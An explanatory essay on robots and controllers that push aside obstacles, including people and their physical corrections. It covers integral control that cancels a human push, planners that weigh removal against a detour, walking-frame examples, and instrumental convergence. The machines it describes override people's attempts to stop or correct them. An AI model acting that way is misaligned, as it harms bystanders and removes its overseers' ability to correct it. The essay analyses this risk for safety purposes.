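# Obstacle removal by machines with narrow goals, and whether the risk grows with capability

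## What it means for a machine to remove an obstacle

A machine removes an obstacle when it pushes aside, overrides or disables something that stands between it and its task, instead of stopping, waiting or going round. Engineers often build this in, since a robot that can shove a box out of a doorway can reach more rooms than one that can only avoid obstacles. It becomes a safety problem when the thing in the way is a person, or a person's attempt to stop or correct the machine. Control engineers study the problem as disturbance rejection, roboticists as navigation among movable obstacles, and AI safety researchers as side effects and instrumental goals.

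Suppose a delivery robot is carrying a meal along a pavement, and a pedestrian who thinks it is going the wrong way holds out an arm in front of it. The robot's *objective* is the quantity or target state that its software drives it towards, which in this case is reaching the customer's door in as little time as possible. The arm is an *obstacle* because it lowers the robot's expected success at that objective. A kerb, a gust of wind or a stop command could also be obstacles. The robot can brake and wait, or steer round the arm. It can also keep driving until the arm gives way, or sound a horn until the pedestrian withdraws it. These last two actions count as removal because they end the arm's effect. The robot is also a *narrow system*, meaning that it has one task, a fixed objective and a short list of actions.

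*Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (Cheon and Shin, 2026) reports on walking alongside commercial delivery robots in two districts of Seoul, for a week in each. Pedestrians consistently gave way. The robots rarely moved first, and instead used a car-horn sound or a polite female voice to prompt people to clear the path. These are partial findings from a paper mainly about fieldwork methods, so they are weak evidence about delivery robots in general. In a more serious incident, according to a police report that 404 Media obtained, a delivery robot at Arizona State University knocked an employee down and then reversed towards her while she was still on the ground. Someone watching from the pavement can't tell whether the software in such cases detected a person, a shape, or only a wheel turning more slowly than it should.

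### Error, object or person

The simplest machines have no internal representation of the arm. Suppose the robot's controller has a target speed of 1 metre per second and the arm slows the robot to 0.6. The controller computes an error of 0.4 and raises the motor's torque. A headwind or a steep ramp could produce the same error and the same response. Control engineers call any outside influence of this kind a *disturbance*.

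Robot arms have long responded to human touch in this way. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) give the example of an arm that carries a mug of coffee at an angle that will spill it. A person pushes the arm to correct the angle. A common type of controller yields to the push but resumes its planned path, including the tilt, once the person lets go. It undoes the correction without having any record that a person made one.

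A robot with a map and a camera or laser scanner can represent the arm as an object with a position, a size and perhaps an estimate of how easily it will move. The estimate can be crude, and the robot does not have to know what the object is to make it. In *Adaptive Cost-Map-based Path Planning in Partially Unknown Environments with Movable Obstacles* (2025), a robot pushes an unfamiliar obstacle and monitors its own progress. If it slows on contact, it classifies the obstacle as heavy, and if it stalls, it classifies the obstacle as impassable and plans another route.

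People fit easily into such a scheme. *Learning Contact-based Navigation in Crowds* (Morgenstein, 2023) proposes a planner that moves through a dense crowd using safe contact and makes no assumptions about how the obstacles behave. *Towards Path-Creative Navigation* (Xi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines pedestrians as a special class of movable objects. Its humanoid robot pushes boxes but asks people to move, because the designers wrote a separate response for that class. This is sensible, but it still depends on the label the robot assigns. If the detector mislabelled a pedestrian as a box, the robot would apply the pushing rule.

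A *human model* also represents a person as an agent with intentions. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, compares it to a theory of mind, which robots would need in addition to the theory of physics they already have. With such a model, the delivery robot could infer that the person's arm means "stop" or "wrong way" and revise its estimate of what people want from it. Losey and colleagues apply this principle to a robot arm, which treats a push as evidence about its objective and changes how it does the rest of the task.

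A machine needs a model of the human for this kind of understanding, but not for removal. To remove the arm, it needs a signal that progress has dropped and an action that restores it. The pedestrian's reasons bear on whether removal is right, but have little effect on whether it works. Even honking, which works through the pedestrian's own decision to step back, doesn't require the robot to have such a model, because its designers can do the modelling in advance and the robot only has to play the sound.

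Whether a machine defers to people or pushes past them does not depend only on whether it has a model of how they behave. Dragan describes an autonomous car with a model of how drivers respond to it. The car sometimes merged in front of people because it predicted that they would slow down, and in a driving simulator it earned significantly more reward than a car that treated people as obstacles. Cars that treat people as obstacles tend to be too cautious and get stuck at four-way stops. Robots often freeze too. *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) describes the planners of its day as either finding another path round a person or halting until the way is free. *Unfreezing Social Navigation* (2022) points out that halting can also be dangerous, because pedestrians may stumble over a robot that stops dead on contact. So the lack of a human model allows forceful behaviour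 but does not cause it. A lot depends on whether the designers made the machine avoid obstacles or remove them when it is blocked.

### When removal pays

Unlike a feedback controller, which reacts to disturbances automatically, a system that plans compares its options before acting. The usual framework for this is the *Markov decision process*, which consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available to the machine, the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a) that scores each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A *policy* is the rule by which the system chooses an action in each state, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

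For the delivery robot, one state is "arm ahead". The action "push" leads to "way clear" with probability p and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. The model includes nothing else about the pedestrian. If the reward is minus one point for every second until delivery, bruising the pedestrian's wrist does not reduce it. The bruise is a *side effect*: a change to the world that the objective neither requires nor penalises. Losey and colleagues bring the person back into the model by treating the person's true objective as a hidden part of the state, which human pushes help to reveal. This turns the problem into a partially observable Markov decision process, which is much harder to solve.

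The choice itself reduces to a short inequality. Let p be the chance that removal succeeds. Let G be the gain if it does, compared with the best alternative, such as going round. Let c be the cost of trying, which the robot pays whether or not the attempt works and which includes any penalty the designers have added. An attempt is then worth pG − c on average, so removal pays when

p × G > c.

With G = 10 and c = 3, trying to remove the obstacle gains points on average only when p exceeds 0.3. At p = 0.2, an attempt loses one point on average, so the robot does better to go round. The robot pushes at p = 0.5, where an attempt gains two points on average.

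Working planners contain versions of this rule. *HINT-VLM* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot that crosses cluttered rough ground. To estimate the cost of trying to push an object aside, its planner adds the cost of walking up to the object, p times the cost of the remaining route if the push works, and (1 − p) times the cost of retreating and taking another route if it fails. It then compares the total with the cost of a plain detour. Suppose walking up costs 3, the cleared route costs 2 more, retreating and taking another route costs 12, and the plain detour also costs 12. Rearranging gives the same numbers as before: G is 12 − 2 = 10, and c is 3 + 12 − 12 = 3. Here p is the chance that a specific robot with a specific controller can move the object, so a better controller can change the decision even when the object is the same.

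Capability enters the rule in more than one place. Greater skill or strength can raise p, and can also lower the effort that forms part of c. A safety penalty pushes the other way by raising c. Xi and colleagues mention a mild real example from earlier work, a "placement cost" that makes a robot less likely to leave a displaced object in a corridor or doorway that people need. With G still at 10, some combinations look like this:

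| Cost of effort | Safety penalty | Total c | Removal pays when p exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | never |
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 0.9 |

The last two rows are the worrying ones. A penalty of 8 rules out removal when the robot's effort is 3, but not when a better arm reduces it to 1. Only a penalty of at least 10, the whole of G, would rule out removal however skilled the robot became.

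But capability can also shrink G. If better steering opens a detour worth 8 of those 10 points, pushing can gain only the other 2, so at c = 3 it is never worthwhile. In *Interactive Navigation for Legged Manipulators with Learned Arm-Pushing Controller* (2025), a robot reached its goal in 49.0 seconds when it could push obstacles with its arm and 113.0 seconds when it had to go around them. A faster or nimbler walker would have gained less by pushing. The inequality alone therefore does not determine whether more capable machines remove more obstacles.

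### From the torpedo to the present question

The idea that a machine can pursue a goal without understanding anything about its surroundings predates modern computing, going back at least to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of wartime work on predicting the paths of enemy aircraft. It calls behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a final condition, and it deals mainly with behaviour that is continually corrected by the remaining distance from the goal, such as that of a target-seeking torpedo. The definition deliberately leaves out the machine's internal structure, so it does not require the torpedo to have any internal representation of what knocks it off course.

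Rosenblueth and colleagues also distinguished between what a system can sense and what it can do with the data. They argued that a bloodhound on a trail does not predict where its quarry will be, because prediction needs information about both time and space, and smell supplies only spatial information. Other animals may have good enough senses but lack the nervous organisation for complicated predictions.

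Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it. He worried about consequences "outside the frame of the strategy of the game", which is close to the modern notion of a side effect. He also thought that the danger of machines dominating people grows as the machines become more efficient and work at a higher psychological level. However, much of his argument rests on speed. A machine that acts faster than people can follow may do its damage before anyone knows to switch it off, even if it is no more intelligent than they are, so on this argument a narrow machine can already be dangerous.

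Later writers extended the worry to much more general systems, through the thesis of instrumental convergence, on which many different final goals favour the same intermediate steps, with no need, as Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* stresses, for a separate drive towards those steps. The worry as it now stands combines three claims:

1. A machine can remove an obstacle, including a person's correction, without a human model.
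2. The risk from this is low for narrow systems.
3. The risk grows with capability.

The claim about human models is the easiest to accept, because neither a feedback loop nor the inequality p × G > c includes a term for anyone's mind. The claims about narrow systems and about capability are empirical, and each uses a word that covers several different things.

One such word is "risk", which combines the probability of harm with its size. The Seoul robots displaced pedestrians all the time, but each displacement only made someone sidestep. A heavy enough machine can be more dangerous even if it almost never touches anyone. If a 20-kilogram robot and a 200-kilogram robot run identical software and hit pedestrians equally often at the same speed, the heavier one brings ten times the kinetic energy to each collision. The probability of harm also differs from p, which measures only whether removal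 *works*, because a push can succeed and hurt nobody, or fail and break a wrist.

"Capability" is looser still. It can mean sensing, prediction, planning or strength, and people often confuse all of these with *authority*, which is the force, range of movement or access that operators permit. These abilities do not all change risk in the same direction. Strength raises p and makes collisions worse. Better planning gives a machine new ways to remove an obstacle and new ways to go round it. Prediction let Dragan's car cut in front of drivers, but it could also help a robot keep clear of them. Sensing can restrain a machine, but better sensing also makes removal more effective. In *Efficient Navigation Among Movable Obstacles using a Mobile Manipulator* (2025), a version of the robot that did not estimate obstacles' properties reached its goal significantly less often.

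*Nudge Before You Push* (2026) describes a patrol robot that presses lightly on a box to estimate its mass. The site's limit determines whether the robot may push the box at all, and the planner separately weighs the push against a detour. The violation rate was 4.3% when the robot judged the nudge by camera and 1.0% when two separate contacts had to agree. The robot may well be strong enough to shift a box that the limit forbids it to push. A site manager can tighten the limit without making the robot worse at seeing, planning or walking.

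## How feedback controllers cancel a human push

A feedback controller runs a loop, often hundreds of times a second. It measures where the machine is, compares that with where it should be, and sets the motor's force according to the difference, called the *error*. A thermostat does this with temperature, and the delivery robot's speed control did it when an arm slowed the wheels. With the right rule for setting the force, the loop can bring the machine all the way back to where it should be, even while a person is still pushing it.

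### A cart on a track

Suppose a motor holds a cart at a mark on a straight track, and a person leans on the cart with a steady 20 newtons (N), roughly the weight of two litres of water. The simplest rule is *proportional* control, in which the motor pushes back in proportion to the error, the cart's distance from the mark. With a stiffness of 200 N per metre, the cart behaves as if a spring tied it to the mark. It slides until the motor's force equals the push, at 20 ÷ 200 = 0.1 m, and stays there while the person leans. A stiffness of 2,000 N/m would cut the offset to 1 cm. No finite stiffness would cut it to zero, because a proportional controller produces no force when the error is zero.

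*Integral* action adds a second term, which accumulates the error over time. If e is the error, the motor force becomes

force = kp × e + ki × (running total of e over time),

where kp is the stiffness and ki sets how fast the second term builds up. Now suppose the cart has come to rest while the person is still pushing. The motor force must then be constant. But the running total keeps changing whenever e is not zero, so the force can only be constant if e = 0, and the cart can rest nowhere except at the mark. The argument is the same for 2 N or 20 N, and for a person, a slope or a sagging cable, because the cause of the force never appears in it.

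This assumes that the cart comes to rest. For a cart of mass m with damping c, the standard stability test requires c × kp > m × ki, so an integral term that builds up too fast makes the cart oscillate instead. A 10-kilogram cart with damping of 50 N·s/m, kp = 200 N/m and ki = 100 N/(m·s) passes easily, since c × kp is 10,000 and m × ki is 1,000. The table uses the same kp and ki but ignores mass and damping, which would smooth the motion without changing where the cart settles.

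| Moment | Distance from the mark, in the direction of the push | Proportional force | Integral force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push begins | 10.0 cm | 20.0 N | 0 N |
| After 2 seconds | 3.7 cm | 7.4 N | 12.6 N |
| After 4 seconds | 1.4 cm | 2.7 N | 17.3 N |
| After 10 seconds | 0.1 cm | 0.1 N | 19.9 N |
| Person lets go | −9.9 cm | −19.9 N | 19.9 N |
| 2 seconds later | −3.7 cm | −7.3 N | 7.3 N |

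After ten seconds the cart is back at the mark with the person still leaning on it, and the integral term has grown to almost exactly the size of the push. When the person lets go, nothing balances that force, so the cart lurches nearly 10 cm past the mark and takes several seconds to creep back. It can hit someone standing on that side even though the push has ended.

The same thing happens on a real robot arm. *Toward Interaction Dynamics* (Cao and Tang, 2026) describes a controller that continuously estimates the force disturbing the arm and subtracts it, which is a more elaborate form of integral action. A person pushed the tool of a UR5e, a common industrial arm, six times with 12 to 24 N, and the tool moved between 0.5 and 3.7 mm. When the person let go, the stored estimate pushed the tool 0.9 to 1.8 mm off target, and it returned to within 0.1 mm of the target in at most 2.9 seconds.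 This is a small test, but the result matches the mathematical prediction.

The estimate combines the push of a hand, other outside forces, joint friction and errors in the controller's model of the arm into one figure. When the experimenters hung a 1.5-kilogram weight on the tool, the estimate rose by about 1.27 times the measured load, probably because it included friction too. Over five pairs of runs, using the estimate still reduced the arm's final error from 1.5 mm to 0.023 mm, which is as fine as its position sensors can measure. In simulation, the controller also tracked a circle just as well when its value for the arm's inertia was 30% too high.

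Control engineers explain this with the *internal-model principle*: to cancel a disturbance completely, a controller must contain something that can generate the same signal. An integrator can generate any constant signal, so it can cancel any constant disturbance. Cao and Tang point out that the designer can make the controller generate other signals instead. Human hands tremble at 8 to 12 cycles a second, and an oscillator at the right frequency would let the controller predict the tremor and cancel it. So a machine could model how the force of a human hand changes over time without representing a person with intentions.

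Cao and Tang limit their claim to tasks where the robot should return to its path under load. They note that when someone is guiding the arm by hand, the displacement may be the command, in which case driving the error to zero is wrong. The controller cannot distinguish these situations from the error alone, so the designer has to decide beforehand which one applies.

### Strength and authority

So far the motor has been able to supply whatever force the controller commanded. Suppose instead that it can deliver at most 15 N. A person pushing with 20 N now exceeds the motor's force by 5 N, so the cart slides away until they stop, even though the control law is the same. The running total also keeps growing while the motor is at its limit, which makes a badly designed cart overshoot even further afterwards. Engineers add a rule called anti-windup to freeze the total. A motor that can deliver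 500 N would cancel the 20 N push with 480 N in reserve, so no normal push could overcome it.

The danger is greater if the person can't step away. Suppose the cart has pinned someone against a wall, 5 cm short of its target position. The proportional term gives 10 N, and the integral term adds another 5 N every second because the error never shrinks. With the 15 N motor, the force stops rising after one second. With the 500 N motor, it climbs for 98 seconds and ends at about the weight of a 51-kilogram mass. Only the force limit differs between the two cases, since the controller is no more intelligent and has no more information about the person.

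A limit like this can come from the motor's strength or from how much authority operators give the controller. In one test, Cao and Tang used software to cap the corrective force on the UR5e at 20 N, whereas their simulations allowed 150 N. A person then pushed with slowly increasing force. The controller reached its cap when the push was only 16 N. While the person held the push at 20 to 25 N, the tool moved 5.4 mm before friction in the joints balanced the rest of the force. The tool was back in place just over a second after the person let go. The authority given to software was also central to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which flight software repeatedly trimmed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

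In Cao and Tang's simulations, planning ahead made almost no difference to how well a controller resisted a push. Their full controller, which estimates the disturbance and plans its forces ten steps ahead, settled 0.033 mm from its target under a repeated 15 N push. Without the planning, it settled 0.035 mm away. With the planning but without the estimate, it settled 2.73 mm away. Planning ability is therefore close to irrelevant for this kind of obstacle removal, but the simulations tested a steady push on a machine with only one way to respond, so little can be inferred from them about more complex situations.

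A machine also doesn't need a model of humans to yield to one. The UR5e's software stopped the arm if its position error stayed above 30 mm or if a joint moved faster than a set speed. A person who pushed the arm far enough out of position and held it there long enough would have stopped it.

### Letting a push change the objective

Robot arms that work near people rarely use the stiffest settings. Losey and colleagues describe two extremes in how designers have handled human force. The robot can resist it and keep to its own path, or go limp on contact and let the person move it. *Impedance control*, the most widely used method, is a compromise. The robot follows its planned path but yields to force like a damped spring, much as the cart did under proportional control. It is safer to touch than a rigid arm, and the person can feel it pulling back toward that path. With all these methods,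 as with the tilted coffee mug, the robot returns to its original plan once contact ends.

Losey and colleagues' alternative is to let the push alter the aim. They suppose that the person has a reward function in mind, which is a weighted sum of features of the task, such as how upright the mug is or how close it stays to the table. The robot knows the features but not the right weights. When someone pushes, it does the following:

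1. It bends its planned path in the direction of the push, to estimate the path that the person would prefer.
2. It scores both paths on each feature.
3. It shifts each weight by the difference between the scores, multiplied by a learning rate.
4. It replans the rest of the task with the new weights.

Suppose the planned path scores 0.3 for closeness to the table, the bent path scores 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.5. The weight on closeness goes up by 0.1, and the arm carries the mug lower from then on, including over parts of the table where nobody has pushed the arm.

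Treating a push as a disturbance means assuming that any given force is equally likely whatever the person wants. By Bayes' rule, the push then leaves the robot's beliefs about what the person wants unchanged. With the learning rate set to zero, the method reduces to ordinary impedance control.

In the first of two user studies, ten people worked with a seven-jointed arm that began each task with the wrong objective. It tipped a cup, carried it too high, or passed it over a laptop. Every participant did all three tasks twice with a learning robot and twice with an impedance-controlled one. Participants used significantly less force and spent less time in contact with the learning robot, which also kept closer to the intended behaviour (p < 0.0001 on each measure). On a seven-point scale for whether the robot understood what they wanted, they gave the learning robot 5.1 and the impedance-controlled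 one 1.7. They did not find the learning robot more predictable (4.7 against 4.9).

These effects are large, but the setting was easy. All ten participants had technical backgrounds. The experimenters chose the correct behaviour and demonstrated it beforehand, and the robot only ever had one weight to learn, on a feature they had already given it. If a person pushes for a reason that none of the robot's features capture, such as a hot pan on the table, the robot can only adjust the weights on the features it has, and may learn the wrong thing.

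A robot with the right features can still learn the wrong thing, because people's corrections are imprecise. Somebody pushing a cup down towards the table may tilt it by accident, and a robot that learns from every aspect of the push then learns to tilt cups. In one simulation, an imperfect person kept pulling the cup slightly towards their own body, so the robot learned to move closer to people, and the person had to make further corrections to undo this. When Losey and colleagues updated only the feature that had changed most, the number of time steps at which the simulated person had to intervene fell from 5.24 to 3.56.

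A second study, with twelve people, compared the two rules. Updating one feature at a time led to significantly fewer changes in the wrong direction, so it helps with accidental teaching. It also ended with a better objective when both the cup's angle and its height were wrong. But when only the height was wrong, it learned the height less accurately, and neither rule reduced the time or force people had to use.

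This method assumes that the person meant to push, so if a passer-by stumbles into the arm, the robot will treat the bump as a correction. The impedance-controlled robot makes the opposite mistake and treats a deliberate correction as a disturbance. I think the learning robot's mistake is usually the better one to risk when the person nearby is its user, and the worse one in a crowd, but neither study tested accidental contact by a bystander. *Enabling Human-Robot Collaboration via Holistic Human Perception and Partner-Aware Control* (Tirupachuri, 2020) has a narrower aim. It proposes controllers that use a partner's physical help with the movement the robot is already making.

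### Thermostats and capable agents

The cart and a much more capable machine each end up in the same place whether or not people interfere. Alex Flint proposes a general definition based on this behaviour in *The ground of optimization*. An *optimising system* is one that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations towards a small set of target configurations, and continues to do so despite perturbations along the way. The definition covers the whole physical system, including the machine and whatever it acts on, and depends only on how that system behaves, so no part of it has to represent the target.

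One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone pauses it and overwrites the guess, the next steps correct the change, and the program eventually prints the same digits. If they instead changed the 2 in the formula to a 3, the program would find the square root of three. The cart likewise cancels a push on its body but follows a change to its mark. Much of the trouble with physical correction comes from people pushing on a machine's state when they want to change its target. Losey and colleagues' method connects pushes on the state to changes in the target.

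The definition includes both a thermostat and a capable agent. A heated room returns to 20°C after someone opens a window for a minute, and an agent returns to its task after an interruption. Flint distinguishes such systems by their *robustness*, meaning how many kinds of perturbation they can absorb and how large those perturbations can be. He compares a ball rolling down into a valley with the same ball accompanied by a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom. Both systems recover if someone moves the ball up the slope. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, the ball alone stops there, while a sufficiently intelligent robot lifts it over.

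The thermostat and the agent are far apart on this measure. A person's attempt to correct a machine is itself a perturbation, so a system that is robust to more kinds of perturbation may also be robust to more kinds of correction. But many systems have what Flint calls *duality*, meaning that the part doing the optimising is easy to tell apart from the part it works on. The optimising part can be fragile even when the other is well protected. A robot that moves a vase may cope with almost anything that happens to the vase, yet stop working after a small fault in its own circuits. Similarly, the cart resists a 20 N push on its frame but doesn't resist being unplugged, because the controller doesn't measure the plug and the motor can't reach it.

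However, the definition leaves out too much to be a good guide to danger. Under it, a robot that walks round a barrier counts the same as one that smashes through it, as long as both reach the target. The definition also covers things nobody would call a machine with a goal, such as Flint's own lone ball. *Defining optimization*, a research group's account of its agenda, still lists an exact definition among its core problems, and adds that even a correct one might not let anyone check a given system in practice.

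Control theory gives more exact results for a smaller class of machines. Cao and Tang prove that their robot arm's error goes to zero if the disturbance is constant, the arm's configuration is fixed, the estimator and controller are both stable, and the motors eventually stop hitting their force limits. Under these conditions, the arm is guaranteed to override a steady human push. The theorem does not cover a person who keeps changing the push, or one strong enough to hold the motors at their limit. An engineer can therefore prevent the arm from overriding a steady push by setting the limit low enough for a person to hold the motors there.

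The guarantee depends on a list of possible actions fixed in advance. The cart's equation has one input, a force along the track, and no choice of gains will make the cart back away for a run-up, wait until the person leaves, or block the person's path. A designer can work out the worst the cart can do from its motor, track and mass. Flint's robot gets the ball over the barrier through an action that isn't in the equation for a rolling ball. Once a machine can find actions its designers did not write down, a proof about how it responds to a force doesn't limit what else the machine might do about the person applying that force.

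## How planning robots decide to move what is in the way

A robot that plans its route may be able to move obstacles as well as go around them. *Navigation Among Movable Obstacles* (Stilman and Kuffner, 2005) made this a standard problem in robotics, usually called NAMO. The robot has a starting point, a goal and a map of fixed objects, which it must avoid, and movable ones, which it can push or pull. It has to find a sequence of walking, grasping and moving objects that gets it to the goal.

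The planner has data on each movable object's outline, mass, centre of mass and resistance to turning. The best plan moves the fewest objects, with ties broken by the least work (force times distance). In one example, the planner had the robot move a table instead of a small sofa because the table was lighter. Stilman and Kuffner suggest that moving fragile objects could also count against a plan, but their planner doesn't include this. It also has no information about what an object is for or who is using it.

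### Searching for a plan

A robot cannot feasibly check every arrangement of a room. An object's placement on the floor is described by two coordinates and a rotation. If each can take 100 values, the object has a million possible placements, and a robot and five objects together have 10³⁶ possible arrangements.

Stilman and Kuffner's planner avoids most of this by first sketching a route that may pass through movable objects, with a penalty that rises with their mass. It takes the first object on the route and looks for the easiest push or pull that opens the next region of free space. If there isn't one, it rules out that option and sketches another route. In simulation it solved a scene with 20 movable objects in 6.5 seconds and one with 90 in only 9 seconds, because most objects never lie on a sensible route. It can fail when a second object has to move first to make room. *Planning and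 Executing Navigation Among Movable Obstacles* (Stilman, Nishiwaki and colleagues, 2006) describes a system of this kind running on a real humanoid robot, the HRP-2.

Those planners needed a full map. A later algorithm by Wu, Levihn and colleagues works in places the robot has not seen before, and makes the comparison between detour and removal explicit. Renault, Saraydaryan and Simonin (2019), in *Towards S-NAMO*, describe its steps:

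1. Find the cheapest route that avoids every known object. This is the plan to beat.
2. Pick a movable object and a direction to push it, and find a route to the spot where the push would start.
3. Simulate the push in short steps. Whenever a new gap opens, find a route from there to the goal.
4. Add up the approach, the push and the onward route. If the total is lower than the best plan so far, keep it instead.
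5. Repeat for other directions and objects, dropping any option once even an optimistic estimate of its cost exceeds the best plan.
6. Carry out the winner. If the push fails or a new obstacle gets in the way, update the map and plan again.

Levihn tested algorithms of this type in simulated spaces with more than 70 obstacles in *Navigation among movable obstacles in unknown environments*. The algorithms find the best available plan as long as pushing one object once in one direction is enough.

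In the original version, the robot assumes by default that any obstacle is movable, and blacklists it only after an attempt to move it fails. A person standing in a doorway would count as movable until the robot had tried and failed to push them.

### A chair and a walking frame

Suppose a robot is carrying linen through a care home and a chair blocks the corridor. The detour takes 30 seconds. Walking up to the chair takes 6 seconds, pushing it aside takes 5 and the rest of the trip takes 7, for a total of 18 seconds. The robot pushes the chair because doing so saves 12 seconds.

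If the chair were a walking frame of the same shape and weight, parked beside its owner, the robot would push it too, because every number in the calculation would stay the same. The owner may be unable to get up without the frame, but the total doesn't include that harm. A force limit like those in safety standards would make the push gentler without changing the decision.

A penalty of 15 seconds for displacing the frame raises the pushing plan's total to 33 seconds, so the robot takes the detour. The penalty works only if the robot recognises the frame and the detour is open. If someone locks the other corridor, a planner that allows any plan with a finite penalty will push the frame.

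A stronger robot can treat more objects as movable. A robot that can push 60 kilograms has the option of moving a 40-kilogram cabinet, which one limited to 20 kilograms must treat as fixed. A stronger robot may also push faster, which can make a fixed penalty too small to stop it from moving an object. In the delivery robot's case, a 1-second push brings the total down to 29 seconds, so the robot moves the walking frame. The designers would have to reset the penalty after every hardware upgrade, but a rule that walking frames are fixed objects would not need changing.

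Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Feasible Navigation Among Movable Obstacles with Discrete-Contact Pushing*, report the same kind of reversal in a tracked robot with an arm that pushes large boxes. The planner picks the plan with the lowest score, which covers the length of the route, how far the box travels, and the robot's own repositioning and changes of grip. In one simulated scene, the detour scored 23.59 and the best pushing plan 25.07, so the planner chose the detour. In a similar scene with a wider corridor, a shorter push was enough, so the pushing plan's score fell to 18.37 and the planner chose to push. The designers tell the robot in advance which boxes are movable.

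The robot's skill mattered as well as its strength. In another scene, the plan it ranked best required shifting and turning a box in a narrow corridor. A robot that pushed with its body couldn't do this and used a longer plan, which took 111 seconds. With an arm that could switch between contact points on the box, the robot carried out the best-ranked plan in 66 seconds.

### The missing people

Renault and colleagues compared 19 approaches to navigation among movable obstacles (NAMO) published since 1991. The planners minimised distance, time, energy, the number of objects moved or the chance of failure. None treated people, or anything else that moves by itself, as a type of obstacle. The standard assumption was that "the robot is the only autonomous agent in the environment".

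This simplification was reasonable for geometry problems but odd for service robots. Researchers in a neighbouring field, socially aware navigation, had been working on robots among people for some 20 years. In *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, Singamaneni, Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues (2023) propose two minimum requirements for such a robot. It must detect people and treat them as special entities whose safety comes first, and its designers must aim to minimise disturbance and discomfort. They add that the robot may have to compromise its own task in a conflict. A planner with no category for people can't meet either requirement.

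Renault and colleagues set three objectives to bring the fields together. A robot should move only objects that people would accept it moving, leave them where they disturb people least, and act safely and comfortably while doing so. Their planner addresses the first two objectives for a robot that works while people are away, such as one that cleans at night.

The planner reverses the earlier default by using a *white list* of objects the robot may move and treating everything else as fixed. A laser scanner may detect an object well before a camera can identify it, so the planner has to route the robot through a spot with a clear view of the object before it can plan to push it. Users also draw *taboo zones* on the map, and the planner rejects any push that would leave an object inside one.

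They tested the zones in one simulated scenario, with two rooms on either side of a corridor and a box in each doorway. The robot had to visit two goals in turn. With a standard planner, it pushed the first box just far enough to get out, which blocked the opposite doorway, and it never reached the second goal. With taboo zones around the doorways and a "precious carpet", it reached both. Trials on a real robot, a Pepper, tested only its ability to push. It moved a bin in a fairly straight line, but a chair on castors drifted unpredictably. Neither test included people, and the simulated robot had perfect sensors.

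### Measuring the mess a robot leaves

Drawing zones by hand is laborious, so the same group automated the choice in *Modeling a Social Placement Cost to Extend Navigation Among Movable Obstacles* (Renault, Saraydaryan and Simonin, 2020). Their method uses only a map of the walls and other fixed obstacles. It finds the centre line of each passage and gives that line a cost based on the passage's width, from 1 where the passage is no wider than a person (0.55 metres) down to 0.5 where it is 3 metres or wider. The cost falls towards the walls, so objects tend to end up at the edges of wide spaces.

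They also introduced measures of the result. The most intuitive is *fragmentation*, the share of the floor space open to a person 0.55 metres wide that lies outside the largest connected region. At 0%, such a person can walk from any open spot to any other. The table compares a version of Stilman and Kuffner's planner with the social planner.

| Simulated scene | Distance, standard | Distance, social | Fragmentation before | After, standard | After, social |
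| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corridor and room | 5.1 m | 5.3 m | 0.4% | 12.6% | 0% |
| Four rooms joined by corridors | 34.2 m | 39.1 m | 23.6% | 74.3% | 0% |
| Room after a party | 11.8 m | 15.5 m | 45.5% | 28.5% | 28.6% |
| Office floor | 32.8 m | 39.9 m | 47.2% | 45.5% | 5.0% |

The social planner travelled 4% to 31% further and usually left the space much better connected. It also helped the robot in the four-room scene, where the standard planner kept pushing an obstacle into the next corridor the robot would need and spent 13.8 seconds planning in total, compared with 2.0 seconds for the social planner.

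These results are promising but easy to overrate. Renault and colleagues tuned the planner's weights by hand on the same four scenes. In the party scene, the social planner did better only on its own total placement cost, which it was built to reduce. The measures also ignore what the objects are, so a robot could improve its score by pushing a walking frame away from its owner and into the far corner of the room. Renault and colleagues recognise a mild version of this problem, noting that a stool would be better left near the tables than against the wall.

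They left environments where people are actually present to future work. The group has continued to develop its software and has released *NAMOSIM*, a motion planner for this kind of navigation (Brown, Saraydaryan and colleagues, 2025).

### Robots that clear their own path

Much recent progress has been in working out what will move and how. Zhang and Kantaros (2025), in *NAMO-LLM*, use a large language model to guide the search for which objects to move, where and in what order. Wang and colleagues use a language model only when another object occupies the space needed for a push. The model suggests what to move first, and a conventional planner checks the suggestion. The learned policy in *Efficient Navigation Among Movable Obstacles using a Mobile Manipulator* estimates properties such as mass and friction while the robot is pushing. *AINav* (2025) criticises the field for concentrating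 on removal, when a robot could also use a low obstacle as a step to climb a higher one.

Xi and colleagues' humanoid pushes boxes but asks people to move, and is unusual in having any procedure for pedestrians. It applies the same test to boxes and people. The obstacle must belong to a movable category, lie in the robot's path, and leave no more than 0.85 metres of clearance on either side. The robot treats people differently only after they pass this test, when it stops, asks them to move and waits for the way to clear. The test covers only the space beside the obstacle, so the robot could ask someone to move even if there were a short detour through the next corridor.

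In 140 simulated trials with doors, boxes and chairs, this selective robot reached its goal 93.6% of the time. A version that interacted with every door or movable object it detected reached its goal 45.0% of the time, and 57.4% of its interactions were unnecessary, compared with 9.7% for the selective robot. Being selective helped even though there was nobody to protect in these trials, because needless pushing wastes time and can block the remaining space. In real corridors, the selective robot succeeded in 8 of 10 trials with doors and objects and 7 of 10 with a pedestrian in the way. A human had to intervene in the other trials.

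"Unnecessary" in these figures means unnecessary for reaching the goal, so pushing the walking frame would count as necessary if the frame blocked the only way through. The rate is a useful measure of wasted effort. It doesn't show whether anyone minded the robot moving things, though it is the closest thing to a measure of disturbance in the recent trials of path-clearing robots.

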